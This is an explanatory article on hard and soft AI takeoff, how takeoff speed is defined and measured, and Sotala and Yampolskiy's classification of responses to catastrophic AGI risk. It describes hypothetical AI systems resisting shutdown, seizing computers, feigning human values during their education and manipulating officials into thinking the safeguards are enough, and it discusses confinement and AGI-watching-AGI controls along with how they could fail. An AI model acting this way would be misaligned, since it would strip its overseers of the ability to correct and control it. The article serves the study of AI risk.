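# Hard and Soft AI Takeoff and the Classification of Responses to Catastrophic AI Risk

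## What an AI takeoff is and why its speed matters

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human abilities to AI that far exceeds them. Researchers disagree about whether it would take days, years or decades. They call a takeoff hard if it is too fast for people to correct errors as it happens, and soft if it is slow enough for people to keep interacting with the systems and adjusting them. The speed matters because many of the researchers' proposals for preventing a disaster, from new laws to new ways of designing AI, would work only if there were time to carry them out.

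A takeoff starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of domains, including new ones. A chess program is narrow AI because it can only play chess. The takeoff ends with superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026) explains that breadth and level of ability are separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Definitions of AGI also vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists some based on economically valuable work, some based on autonomy and one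 based on the ability to automate AI research. A system could meet one definition but not another, so people who agree on everything it can do may still disagree about whether a takeoff has begun.

In December 2026, AI is close enough to AGI that people dispute whether it has arrived. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about that time. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how efficiently AI systems learn new skills, called Astra the best model it had ever tested but does not accept a top score on its puzzles as proof of AGI.

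A catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, and an existential risk is one that threatens human extinction. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey published online in *Physica Scripta* in December 2014, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at ten million deaths. People could cause a catastrophe by using AGI for weapons or a political takeover, but the survey concentrates on systems that cause harm their owners never intended. Alignment is the work of preventing such harm by making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend.

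### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of a takeoff its classic form in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture at IBM. He described a machine capable enough to design a better machine, and predicted an "explosion" after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. Good thought the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people, an early statement of the alignment problem.

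Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned the idea into a short argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

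The explosion depends on a repeating process, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes. A first AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its maker at making AI. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, including for cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. AI systems already take part in the loop. One found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation neural networks depend on, and others help write the code of new systems.

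Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises support only the claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could. They don't establish how much better it would be, how long the design would take, or whether the next round would bring as large a gain. If improvements become harder to find faster than the designers become better at finding them, progress slows down even when the designers are machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a similar doubt from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who pointed out that there are no good examples of algorithms that could be improved indefinitely.

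*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) raises a separate objection to Good, arguing that disruptive innovation needs empirical investigation, which takes time that no amount of intelligence can remove. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however intelligent its designer. The objection is strongest for knowledge that comes from the physical world, and weaker for parts of AI research where a system can test an idea on a computer in an afternoon.

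Good became more pessimistic about the intelligence explosion. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Its best-known sentence calls that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the sentence usually omit this condition. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, Good suspected that "survival" in the paper's opening should be replaced by "extinction," because he had come to think that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

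### Two paths to catastrophe

Good's intelligence explosion is only one way machines could gain power over people. Sotala and Yampolskiy give two arguments for catastrophic risk, and the first does not assume an intelligence explosion.

Firms replace workers with machines when the machines cost less, work faster or make fewer errors. Narrow AI limits this process because engineers often have to modify or redesign a system for each new task, whereas an AGI could learn the task itself. As machines take over routine work, the remaining work requires more adaptability, which increases the reward for building AGI. Machines then take over decisions as well as labor. An AGI might run a company, or it might do so many small tasks that the human executives could not manage without it. Either way, the systems become harder to replace every year, and people might be unable to replace them by the time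 they had stopped being subservient. The stock market "flash crash" of 2010, to which rapid automated trading contributed, was a small version of this problem. Automated systems can do this sort of damage before a human supervisor can react.

The second argument is that AGIs could suddenly become far more numerous or far more intelligent. Such a jump would be easier for them than for any biological species because they are software. The first AGI might be very expensive to develop, but a copy of it needs only a computer to run on.

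Both arguments explain how AI systems could gain power, but harm follows only if the systems also use it badly. Indifference to people would be enough for that, although many people imagine a machine that hates its makers. Sotala and Yampolskiy draw on work by Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that some kinds of behavior help with almost any goal. Suppose a powerful system's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More computers would help, so it has a reason to acquire them, including computers that belong to someone else. It can't calculate anything once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. A more capable version would find more digits, so it has a reason to improve itself, even if its designers never planned for that. The goal doesn't involve people, so they matter to the system only as obstacles or material. The AI theorist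 Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that human beings consist of atoms that an AI could use for something else.

Some writers disagree. Blay Whitby argues that AGIs would have no particular motive to act against people, and another writer in the survey holds that a machine would do so only if someone programmed it to value itself above them. The pi example answers the second objection, since the system protects itself without valuing itself at all. But the example assumes a system that pursues one fixed goal as efficiently as it can, like the rational agent of economic theory. Finding out how closely real AI systems resemble that agent requires studying the systems, because the theory cannot settle it.

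The obvious remedy is to give machines human values, but this is hard because nobody has managed to write those values down. A machine instructed to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains to make their preferences easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky argues that leaving out even one value can ruin the result, even though values have varied so much between cultures and generations that a small core might seem enough. For example, a machine that respected every value except novelty could fill the solar system with minds that repeat a single pleasant experience forever. Sotala and Yampolskiy think people often forget that making one AGI safe does not solve the problem. Nearly all AGIs must be safe, or something must prevent the unsafe ones from doing great harm.

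### Three routes to a hard takeoff

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a hard takeoff as one in which an AGI gains power extraordinarily fast and takes effective control of the world within a few years or less, though other authors use different cutoffs. Sotala and Yampolskiy give three ways a hard takeoff could happen.

A **hardware overhang** occurs if computers become powerful enough for AGI before anyone has written the software, so that many copies can run as soon as the software exists. The survey cites two estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, 10¹⁴ operations per second from the roboticist Hans Moravec and 10¹⁷ from Bostrom. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 could perform about 10¹⁶, enough to run a hundred AGIs at human speed if each needed Moravec's figure, or one at a tenth of human speed if it needed Bostrom's. The comparison is rough, since the brain and supercomputer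 figures are for different kinds of operation, but it shows how much the size of an overhang depends on the computing power AGI would need, which nobody knows well. The speed of the transition also depends on how the software improves. A long series of 1% upgrades would produce a gradual transition even with plenty of spare hardware, whereas a single upgrade from chimpanzee level to human level would produce an abrupt one.

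In a **speed explosion**, intelligent machines design faster hardware, then run on it and design the next generation sooner. Suppose the first generation takes two years to develop, and each generation doubles the AGI's speed. The second then takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. If the pattern held, every later generation would arrive before the end of the fourth year. Physical limits on hardware would eventually end the pattern, but by then machines might do most tasks far faster than people. A speed explosion also requires automated factories, because if people must build each chip plant at a human pace, the intervals stop shrinking no matter how fast the machines design.

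An **intelligence explosion** in the survey's sense is Good's scenario, in which the quality of thought improves rather than its speed. An AGI might, for example, discover a better method of learning, and its successor could use that method to find a still better one that the first system could never have found, however long it worked. Yudkowsky considers such an explosion likely, based on a contrast with evolution. Natural selection made people more intelligent, but the process of selection stayed essentially the same, and people have been unable to rewrite their own minds. A mind that could edit itself would be improving the process that produces its improvements. The argument assumes that large improvements of this kind exist. J. Storrs Hall doubted that an AGI would pursue them alone, because it would do better to specialize and trade, as people and firms do. Even then, a whole community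 of AGIs trading with one another could improve rapidly and leave humans behind.

The routes could occur together and reinforce one another. A takeoff might also start soft and turn hard. For example, ten years of slow progress could create a false sense of security before a hardware breakthrough sped it up. Partial automation could mislead people too. Suppose that machines do their share of AI research almost instantly, so that the pace depends on the share left to people. Cutting the human share from all of the work to half doubles the speed, which may look manageable. Cutting it to 1% makes research a hundred times as fast as at the start and fifty times as fast as when people did half. (Sotala and Yampolskiy give ninety-nine times for the step from half to 1%, which is too high.) Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end, when people have grown used to modest gains.

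### What speed does to a response

If a law takes three years to pass and legislators start work when the takeoff begins, the law will be in force for the last seven years of a ten-year takeoff. A six-month takeoff would end two and a half years before the law took effect, whatever its content. Legislators may also start late because, as Sarma and colleagues note, a rapid acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before it had much effect on the wider economy.

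Technical work faces the same constraint. In a soft takeoff, researchers could improve machines' ethical behavior step by step, fixing problems as they arose, without first needing a complete theory of human values. A hard takeoff leaves little room for trial and error, so most of the work would have to be done beforehand. Ord adds that recursive self-improvement would probably make AI capabilities grow faster relative to safety research, deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to understand what is happening. Each new model would be a larger jump from the last, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. The gap between a leading developer and a rival a few months behind would also widen, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

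A fast takeoff would strain governments well beyond AI policy. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress within a few years. In that scenario, governments would face new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and the moral claims of digital beings in rapid succession, and many of their decisions would be hard to reverse.

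Yudkowsky concludes that planners should assume a hard takeoff, since it would give the least time to prepare and correct mistakes. But a soft takeoff would allow many AGIs to compete, and those with the least regard for human values might prevail. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore hoped for a response, or a combination of responses, that would work at either speed.

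## How hard and soft takeoff are defined and measured

Sotala and Yampolskiy take their division into hard and soft takeoffs from Bugaj and Goertzel. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel asked how people could teach an early AGI to behave ethically, and they described three scenarios that would leave different amounts of time to teach it.

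In a capped intelligence scenario, hardware or software limits keep the AGI at a level comparable with people, so its teachers can go on correcting it as they would correct a child. In a soft takeoff, the AGI may grow far beyond people, but slowly enough for them to keep interacting with it as it grows. Its growth might be slow because developers restrained it or because nothing made it fast. In a hard takeoff, the AGI reaches some unknown threshold and then leaps beyond human understanding. Bugaj and Goertzel report guesses that the leap would take anywhere from a few milliseconds to weeks or months. Nobody can correct the AGI during the leap, so the outcome depends on the values it had beforehand. Bugaj and Goertzel thought that only an irresponsible team would launch an uncapped AGI without first training a capped version.

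Sotala and Yampolskiy kept the three scenarios but let a hard takeoff last up to a few years, because they thought that might easily be too little time for society to react properly. Bugaj and Goertzel had in mind the corrections made by a teacher who works with an AGI every day. Such a teacher could correct a great deal in two years, while a legislature might not pass a single law in that time. A two-year takeoff is therefore too long to count as hard under Bugaj and Goertzel's definition, but it does count as hard under Sotala and Yampolskiy's.

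### Bostrom's time scales and formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Barnett, in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a comparison of about a dozen definitions, explains that Bostrom measures from when a system is roughly at human level to when it is vastly more capable than all of humanity's intellects combined. This endpoint comes much later than the point at which a system outperforms the best individual in nearly every field, so the same takeoff lasts longer by Bostrom's definition than by one that ends at that earlier point.

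Other authors use the same words for different lengths of time. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, part of an AI safety textbook from a French research center, uses "slow" and "soft" interchangeably for a takeoff that lasts months or years. A nine-month takeoff is slow for CeSIA, moderate for Bostrom and hard for Sotala and Yampolskiy. According to the research group AI Impacts, the criteria for deciding that a takeoff has occurred are also usually ambiguous.

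Bostrom also gave a formula for the speed of improvement:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose researchers put in 100 units of effort a year and each point of intelligence takes 20 units, so the system gains five points a year. If AI systems join the work and raise the effort to 400 units, the gain rises to 20 points a year. But if the easy improvements have run out by then and each point takes 80 units, the system still gains only five points a year.

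The formula is more useful for organizing an argument than for measuring a takeoff, since there is no unit of intelligence. It shows that people who disagree about takeoff speed need to argue about whether effort would grow faster than difficulty once AI systems did the research.

### Christiano's output test

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses world output, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year, and so does not require a measure of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker AI systems would transform the economy before very powerful ones existed.

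Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be much faster than any global growth in modern times.

Here are two invented series for world output, both starting at 100:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
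|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 100 | 110 | 130 | 160 | 205 | 290 | 450 | 900 |
| Series B | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 113 | 118 | 130 | 260 |

In both series, output first doubles within a single year between years 6 and 7. Series A passes the test for a slow takeoff because its output had already doubled between years 0 and 4. Series B fails because its output grew only from 106 to 130, or about 23%, in the four years up to year 6. Its output more than doubles between years 3 and 7, but that four-year period includes the one-year doubling, so it does not end before the one-year doubling begins.

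Barnett points out a third possibility, that output never doubles within a year. He calls this "no takeoff" and suggests about 30% a year as the upper limit on growth. This scenario is compatible with superintelligence, since a very intelligent machine need not make the economy grow quickly.

The series also show why the word "slow" is misleading. Series A is the slow takeoff, yet its output is higher than Series B's in every year after the start. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* makes this point by laying one curve over the other. The world changes sooner in a slow takeoff because early AI systems already do useful work. Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, thinks a smooth takeoff may even take less calendar time, because AI would help develop better AI from early on, and prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp," or "soft" and "hard." Christiano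 has described a slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution lasted from 1760 to 1850, a slow takeoff would last between about eleven months and nine years.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) compares each doubling time with the next, because a pass-or-fail test cannot distinguish a narrow pass from an easy one. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2 and then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. After a 24-year doubling, a steady ratio of 2 gives doublings of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 years, so the first doubling that takes less than a year starts 22.5 years later. A steady ratio of 4 gives doublings of 6 and 1.5 years, so it starts 7.5 years later.

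The ratios can also be compared with historical ones. The doubling time fell from 223 years around 1820 to 83 around 1870 and 33 around 1913, which gives ratios of 2.7 and 2.5. All the ratios since have been below 2. Davidson's best guess for AI was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2. But he also gave a chance of more than 20% to a ratio above 8, which has not occurred since at least 1100.

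Christiano now thinks very powerful AI could come too soon for his own test to give the answer he expected. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published in November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. Four years of 3% growth would raise output by only about 13%, far short of doubling it. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output doubled in the following year, the takeoff would be fast by the 2018 test. But if shortages of factories and power slowed growth for several years, output might double over four years first, and the takeoff would be slow.

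### Whether output changes too late

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) objects to measuring takeoff by GDP because economic growth may lag behind powerful AI. He argues that the important moment for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come years before output starts to grow unusually fast.

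He gives several reasons. The skills an AI would need to win a political or military struggle might be easier to develop than those needed to run an economy. They might also be worth paying for sooner, since a political faction could afford an AI adviser that cost a million dollars a day to run, but no firm would replace an ordinary office worker with one. Designing and testing new products and building factories for them takes time, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Regulation could also keep AI out of much of the economy until a system was powerful enough to get around the rules.

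Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it would have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this. Yet world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not speed up much until about 1850. He admits that the analogy is far from perfect and that the point of no return might come at the same time as faster growth, or after it. The example is enough to support his claim, which is only that the two need not happen together.

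Kokotajlo reports that Christiano disagreed, arguing that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy each generation and speed up the economy before a much better one existed. Commenting on Kokotajlo's post, Barnett cited contrary evidence from economists, who have found that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can reduce output at first because firms have to reorganize to use them.

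Kokotajlo would define a takeoff as slower if, before the point of no return, small AI failures give people a chance to learn, AI systems vary in design, many people are alarmed about the risk, many projects share the lead, and new technology has already made the world strange and turbulent. These conditions are more relevant to safety planning than output is, but they are much harder to measure, and Kokotajlo concedes that his definition has no precise criteria.

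### Capability and impact

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree partly about which process to time. Davidson distinguishes between capability takeoff, which is how fast AI systems collectively approach and surpass human intelligence, and impact takeoff, which is how fast their effect on the world grows from significant to transformative.

Either AI capabilities or their economic impact can grow faster than the other. Capabilities might jump within months while regulation and safety concerns kept the systems out of most industries, and those barriers might take decades to remove. Or capabilities might grow steadily while each new generation spread through the economy faster than the last, so that most of the impact came late and all at once. Davidson's extreme case is an economy whose rules block nearly all use of AI until a misaligned AGI suddenly takes power, with no warning in economic statistics.

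One of Davidson's measures of impact is the time it takes world economic growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Growth of 5% would be clearly above the recent rate. At 20%, output doubles in less than four years, and he expects people to struggle to keep up. Barnett describes another measure, from the researcher Tobias Baumann, which is how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises. This measure doesn't require deciding when AI reaches "human level," which Baumann thinks will happen at different times for different skills.

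For capability, Davidson measures the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020, and he includes the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. "Readily" means that organizations could make the necessary changes profitably and within a year. There must also be enough computing power for AI to replace everyone who does the tasks.

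The length of this period depends on how much more computation the better system needs and how quickly developers can supply it. Suppose that, with 2020 algorithms, AGI would take a million times as much computation to train as some weaker system. In one of Davidson's examples, spending grows at 30% a year, while the computation a dollar buys and the efficiency of algorithms each grow at 40%. These are continuous rates, so they add up to 110% a year, and a millionfold increase takes about 13 years. The example holds the rates constant, whereas Davidson's full model lets AI speed up its own development.

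Davidson trusts his forecasts of capability more than his forecasts of impact, because impact also depends on regulation, equipment and the work of integrating AI into firms. In his growth model, even unlimited cognitive labor would raise output only about fourfold if the world's technology and physical capital stayed the same. However, statisticians already measure output, unlike the share of tasks that AI could readily automate.

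Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, imagines AI that can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She measures takeoff speed by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. This measure does not depend on output or on the definition of superintelligence, a word she finds "slippery." On the fast view, AI improves itself for months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries of progress arrive within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI cannot speed itself up this much until machines also do the physical work behind it, such as making chips, so physical technology starts to speed up earlier and the world becomes unrecognizable over several years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the catastrophic risk expect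 neither, and think automated research will do little more than sustain the present pace.

Her measure makes the stakes of a race easy to calculate. A country six months ahead in AI is 50 years ahead in technology if AI produces 100 years of progress per calendar year, but only one year ahead if AI produces two years of progress per calendar year.

### Four questions inside one word

People who call a takeoff "hard" may be answering any of four separate questions.

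Takeoffs can differ in how long they last, which is all that Bostrom's categories describe, and in whether progress is continuous. AI Impacts measures a jump by the number of years of past progress it equals. If a test score usually rises by two points a year and a new system adds twenty, the jump is worth ten years. Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as an extrapolation of past progress would suggest. It is difficult to choose which period to extrapolate from, since a forecaster who extended the trend of the 1700s would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

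Continuous progress can still be very fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "discontinuous" only for a switch to a new mode of growth, and describes a single trend whose growth rate keeps rising as continuous but fast. Progress without jumps can also fail Christiano's test. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI output grows tenfold every year, from 0.03 to 0.3, 3, 30 and then 300. Total output stays at about 100 for the first two years, then rises to 103, 130 and 400. AI output grew at the same rate throughout, but total output barely changed until AI's share became large, and then more than tripled in a year.

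A third question is whether one project pulls ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed mainly about this. In Barnett's account, Yudkowsky's hard takeoff is a single system that quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. Hanson thinks it unlikely that one project, or even a few, could get far ahead of everyone else. He also argues that computer emulations of human brains could make the economy double in months, though people often call his view slow. Eric Drexler, another critic of the single-system picture, expects many specialized AI services to improve one another, rather than one system improving only itself.

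The last question, which Christiano tests, is when the effects become visible in the economy. The table shows which of the four questions each definition answers, with a dash for those it leaves open.

| Definition | Duration | Continuity | One project ahead | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugaj and Goertzel | Hard: months or less | Hard: a leap past a threshold | — | — |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | Hard: a few years or less | — | Hard: an AGI takes control of the world | — |
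| Bostrom | Fast: minutes to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or centuries | — | — | — |
| CeSIA | Fast: days or hours. Slow: months or years | Separate question | Separate question | — |
| Yudkowsky | Hard: too quick for the world to keep control | — | Hard: one system outstrips the rest | — |
| Hanson | Economy doubles in months | Switch to a faster mode of growth | No project far ahead | Very large |
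| Barnett (continuous takeoff) | — | In line with past progress | — | — |
| Christiano | — | — | — | Slow: a four-year doubling of output comes before a one-year doubling |
| Kokotajlo | — | Slower: small failures give warning | Slower: many projects share the lead | Rejected as a measure |
| Davidson (capability) | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | — | — | — |
| Davidson (impact) | Years from 5% to 20% growth | — | — | Growth of world output |
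| Baumann | Time for AI's economic share to rise | — | — | AI's share of economic activity |
| Cotra | — | — | — | Years of physical technology progress per calendar year |

Two of these definitions give opposite results for one of Kokotajlo's scenarios. A government joins forces with a leading technology company, requisitions the country's largest computing centers and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AGI is good at predicting human behavior and soon persuades officials that the existing safeguards are sufficient and that the critics are hysterical. People have now passed the point of no return, with little warning and with a single project in the lead, so Kokotajlo considers this a fast takeoff. But the AGI is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, and lowering the cost and getting around the remaining restrictions takes years. World output grows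 gradually and doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

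## The 2014 classification of responses: society, outside limits and inner design

By 2013, writers had proposed dozens of ways to prevent an AGI catastrophe, in books, journals, blogs and unpublished manuscripts. Sotala and Yampolskiy collected them in an 82-page technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Sotala, who did most of the writing, called it the first comprehensive survey of the field and tried to include every major kind of proposal, even doing nothing. The journal version has 33 pages and 314 references. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out too late for Sotala and Yampolskiy to take it properly into account.

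Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals by what each one acts on. Societal proposals act on people and institutions. External constraints limit an AGI from outside, and internal constraints are features of its design or goals. A society could adopt several proposals at once, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought it might have to. The table shows their classification tree and their verdict on each response.

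| Branch | Response | Variants | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal proposals | Do nothing | AGI is distant; little risk; "let them kill us" | Rejected |
| | Integrate AGIs into society | Legal and economic controls; positive values | Only alongside safe AGI designs |
| | Regulate research | Review boards; safety research; differential technological progress; international mass surveillance | Promising in the medium term |
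| | Enhance human capabilities | — | Promising in the medium term |
| | Relinquish the technology | Outlaw AGI; restrict hardware | Rejected |
| External constraints | AGI confinement | Safe questions; virtual worlds; resetting; checks and balances | Promising in the medium term |
| | AGI enforcement | — | Only alongside safe AGI designs |
| Internal constraints | Oracle AI | — | Promising in the medium term |
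| | Top-down design | Three laws of robotics; categorical imperative; "voluntary joyous growth"; utilitarianism; value learning | Value learning promising in the long term |
| | Bottom-up and hybrid design | Evolutionary invariants; evolved morality; reinforcement learning; human-like AGI | Human-like AGI promising in the long term, the rest rejected |
| | AGI Nanny | — | Some promise, but may not be feasible |
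| | Formal verification | — | Important aid to other designs |
| | Motivational weaknesses | High discount rates; easily satisfied goals; calculated indifference; programmed restrictions; legal machine language | Promising in the medium term |

### Societal proposals

**Doing nothing** would save effort for more urgent problems, but it is reasonable only for someone who is confident about the future. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that anyone who ignores the risk completely must firmly believe at least one of four propositions:

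1. AGI is very remote.
2. AGI would pose no major risk even if someone created it.
3. People can do very little effective work on the problem yet.
4. It would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity.

Against the first, they pointed out that experts disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive, so nobody could be highly confident that it was far away or near. An unlikely risk can also be worth studying. By one estimate, an asteroid large enough to threaten civilization hits the Earth every 100,000 years, a chance of about 0.1% per century. They thought AGI within a century was considerably more likely than that, and people generally consider even asteroid defense worth studying.

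The physicist David Deutsch supported the second proposition by arguing that superintelligence is impossible. In his view, human minds can already reason about anything, so computers could at most speed up the experiments that test theories. But an AGI could be dangerous without having a better kind of mind. Other things being equal, one that thought twice as fast as a person would win any intellectual contest with a time limit, and it could also copy itself. Against the third proposition, the paper cites Yudkowsky's point that early research might show whole classes of AGI design to be unsafe before anyone had invested heavily in them.

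The AI researcher Hugo de Garis defended the fourth proposition. He argued that the survival of one planet's inhabitants is irrelevant on a cosmic scale, and that more intelligent beings should replace less intelligent ones. His argument depends on the assumption that intelligence makes a being valuable. Bostrom had described how a highly intelligent civilization might lack consciousness, or might have no use for humor, love or art.

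**Integration** would give people and AGIs a shared legal and economic order that both had reason to uphold, such as one that protected human property. Its main weakness is that some AGIs might never adopt cooperative values, whatever society they joined. The inventor Ray Kurzweil hoped that AGIs would reflect good values if people fostered them among themselves. But societies cannot reliably instill chosen values even in people, and most cult members eventually leave. An AGI might also pretend to share human values throughout its education.

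**Regulation** would restrict dangerous research and direct effort toward safety. Its main weakness is that almost every country would have to cooperate, even though the first to build AGI might gain an enormous advantage. Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed review boards like those that oversee medical experiments at universities. A board could supervise an AGI project, limit its funding or ban it. Grant Wilson suggested a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern." If so, states would have to regulate it or temporarily prohibit it. John McGinnis opposed regulating AGI development and wanted governments to fund safety research instead.

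Regulators could also pursue differential technological progress, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. It is often unclear which technologies belong in which group. Better communication networks might let a hostile AGI reach more machines, or they might be more resilient to attack. It is also unclear whether AGI itself should be delayed. Yudkowsky considered AGI development dangerous until researchers knew which designs were safe. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt replied, in effect, that waiting was risky too, because progress would be gradual if developers started while hardware was still primitive, whereas a long delay could create the hardware overhang that makes a takeoff abrupt.

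**Enhancement** would raise human abilities so that people could keep up with AGIs. Its main weakness is that AGIs would probably overtake the enhanced people eventually. The most ambitious version is uploading, which means copying the information in a brain to a computer and running the mind there. Yudkowsky doubted that uploading would come before AGI. He thought it much easier for engineers who understand aerodynamics to build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it could carry passengers. Sotala and Yampolskiy countered that someone who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one.

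If uploading did come first, a team of uploaded researchers could work on the other responses. If they ran at a hundred times human speed, they would do a century's work in a year. But the team would have so much power that everyone else would need to trust it. Uploads might also change over generations, because employers would copy the most productive workers. This would favor minds that did not object to being deleted as long as another copy survived.

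**Relinquishment** means giving up research or hardware that could lead to AGI. Its main weakness is that nobody has ever permanently given up such a widely useful technology. The environmentalist Bill McKibben cited China's abandonment of seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 1600s as precedents, but China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. Western countries did stop using the pesticide DDT and CFC refrigerants, but these had reasonable substitutes, and AGI probably has none. James Hughes added that countries which gave up biological weapons could keep doing peaceful vaccine research, whereas AGI research has no clear line between safe and dangerous work.

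Anthony Berglas went further than most, proposing that governments outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, but he later decided that this could not work. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected all relinquishment proposals because they have most of the problems of regulation in a more severe form, with no precedent or theoretical reason to expect success. Their historical argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary halt, because a ban that eventually collapsed might still have lasted long enough for safety research to catch up.

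### External constraints

**Confinement** restricts an AGI to a limited environment so that people can study or use it without giving it free access to the world. Its main weakness is that the guards may be far less intelligent than the system they guard.

One variant, which Yampolskiy proposed, is to ask only "safe questions," those a person could answer without a superintelligence. A researcher with two possible cancer treatments might ask which to test first, and the answer would only speed up a discovery the researcher could have made anyway. Developers could instead observe an AGI in a virtual world before deciding whether to release it, or erase its memory after each job. They could also check its honesty by asking questions whose answers they already knew or comparing answers from several different AGIs.

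All these limits make an AGI less useful. The philosopher David Chalmers noted that people could not observe a perfectly sealed system, so a useful one must have some effect on the outside world. Sotala and Yampolskiy found a consensus that external constraints might gain time with less advanced AGIs but would fail against superintelligent ones. They still saw value in cheap, ready-made confinement software, because a team that produced an AGI unexpectedly might have made no other preparations, and its system might be limited enough for simple measures to contain it. But they were cautious about recommending the software, because a team might run it and assume it had done enough to be safe.

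**AGI enforcement** uses AGIs to watch other AGIs, since they could follow events too fast or complicated for people. Its main weakness is that the watchers must have values compatible with human ones. Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain in which people check an AGI slightly above their own level, that AGI checks a slightly more intelligent one, and so on up to a superintelligence, but the chain would fail if any one link did. Goertzel and Pitt preferred a community of roughly equal AGIs that would restrain any member that misbehaved. This protects against a fault in one system but not against a fault that most of them share. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore considered enforcement more a way of applying internal constraints than a separate solution.

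### Internal constraints

Yudkowsky distinguished two ways a design can fail. In a technical failure, the system does not work as its makers expected. In a philosophical failure, it works as designed, but its makers designed it to do the wrong thing. Most of the survey's discussion of internal constraints is about philosophical failure.

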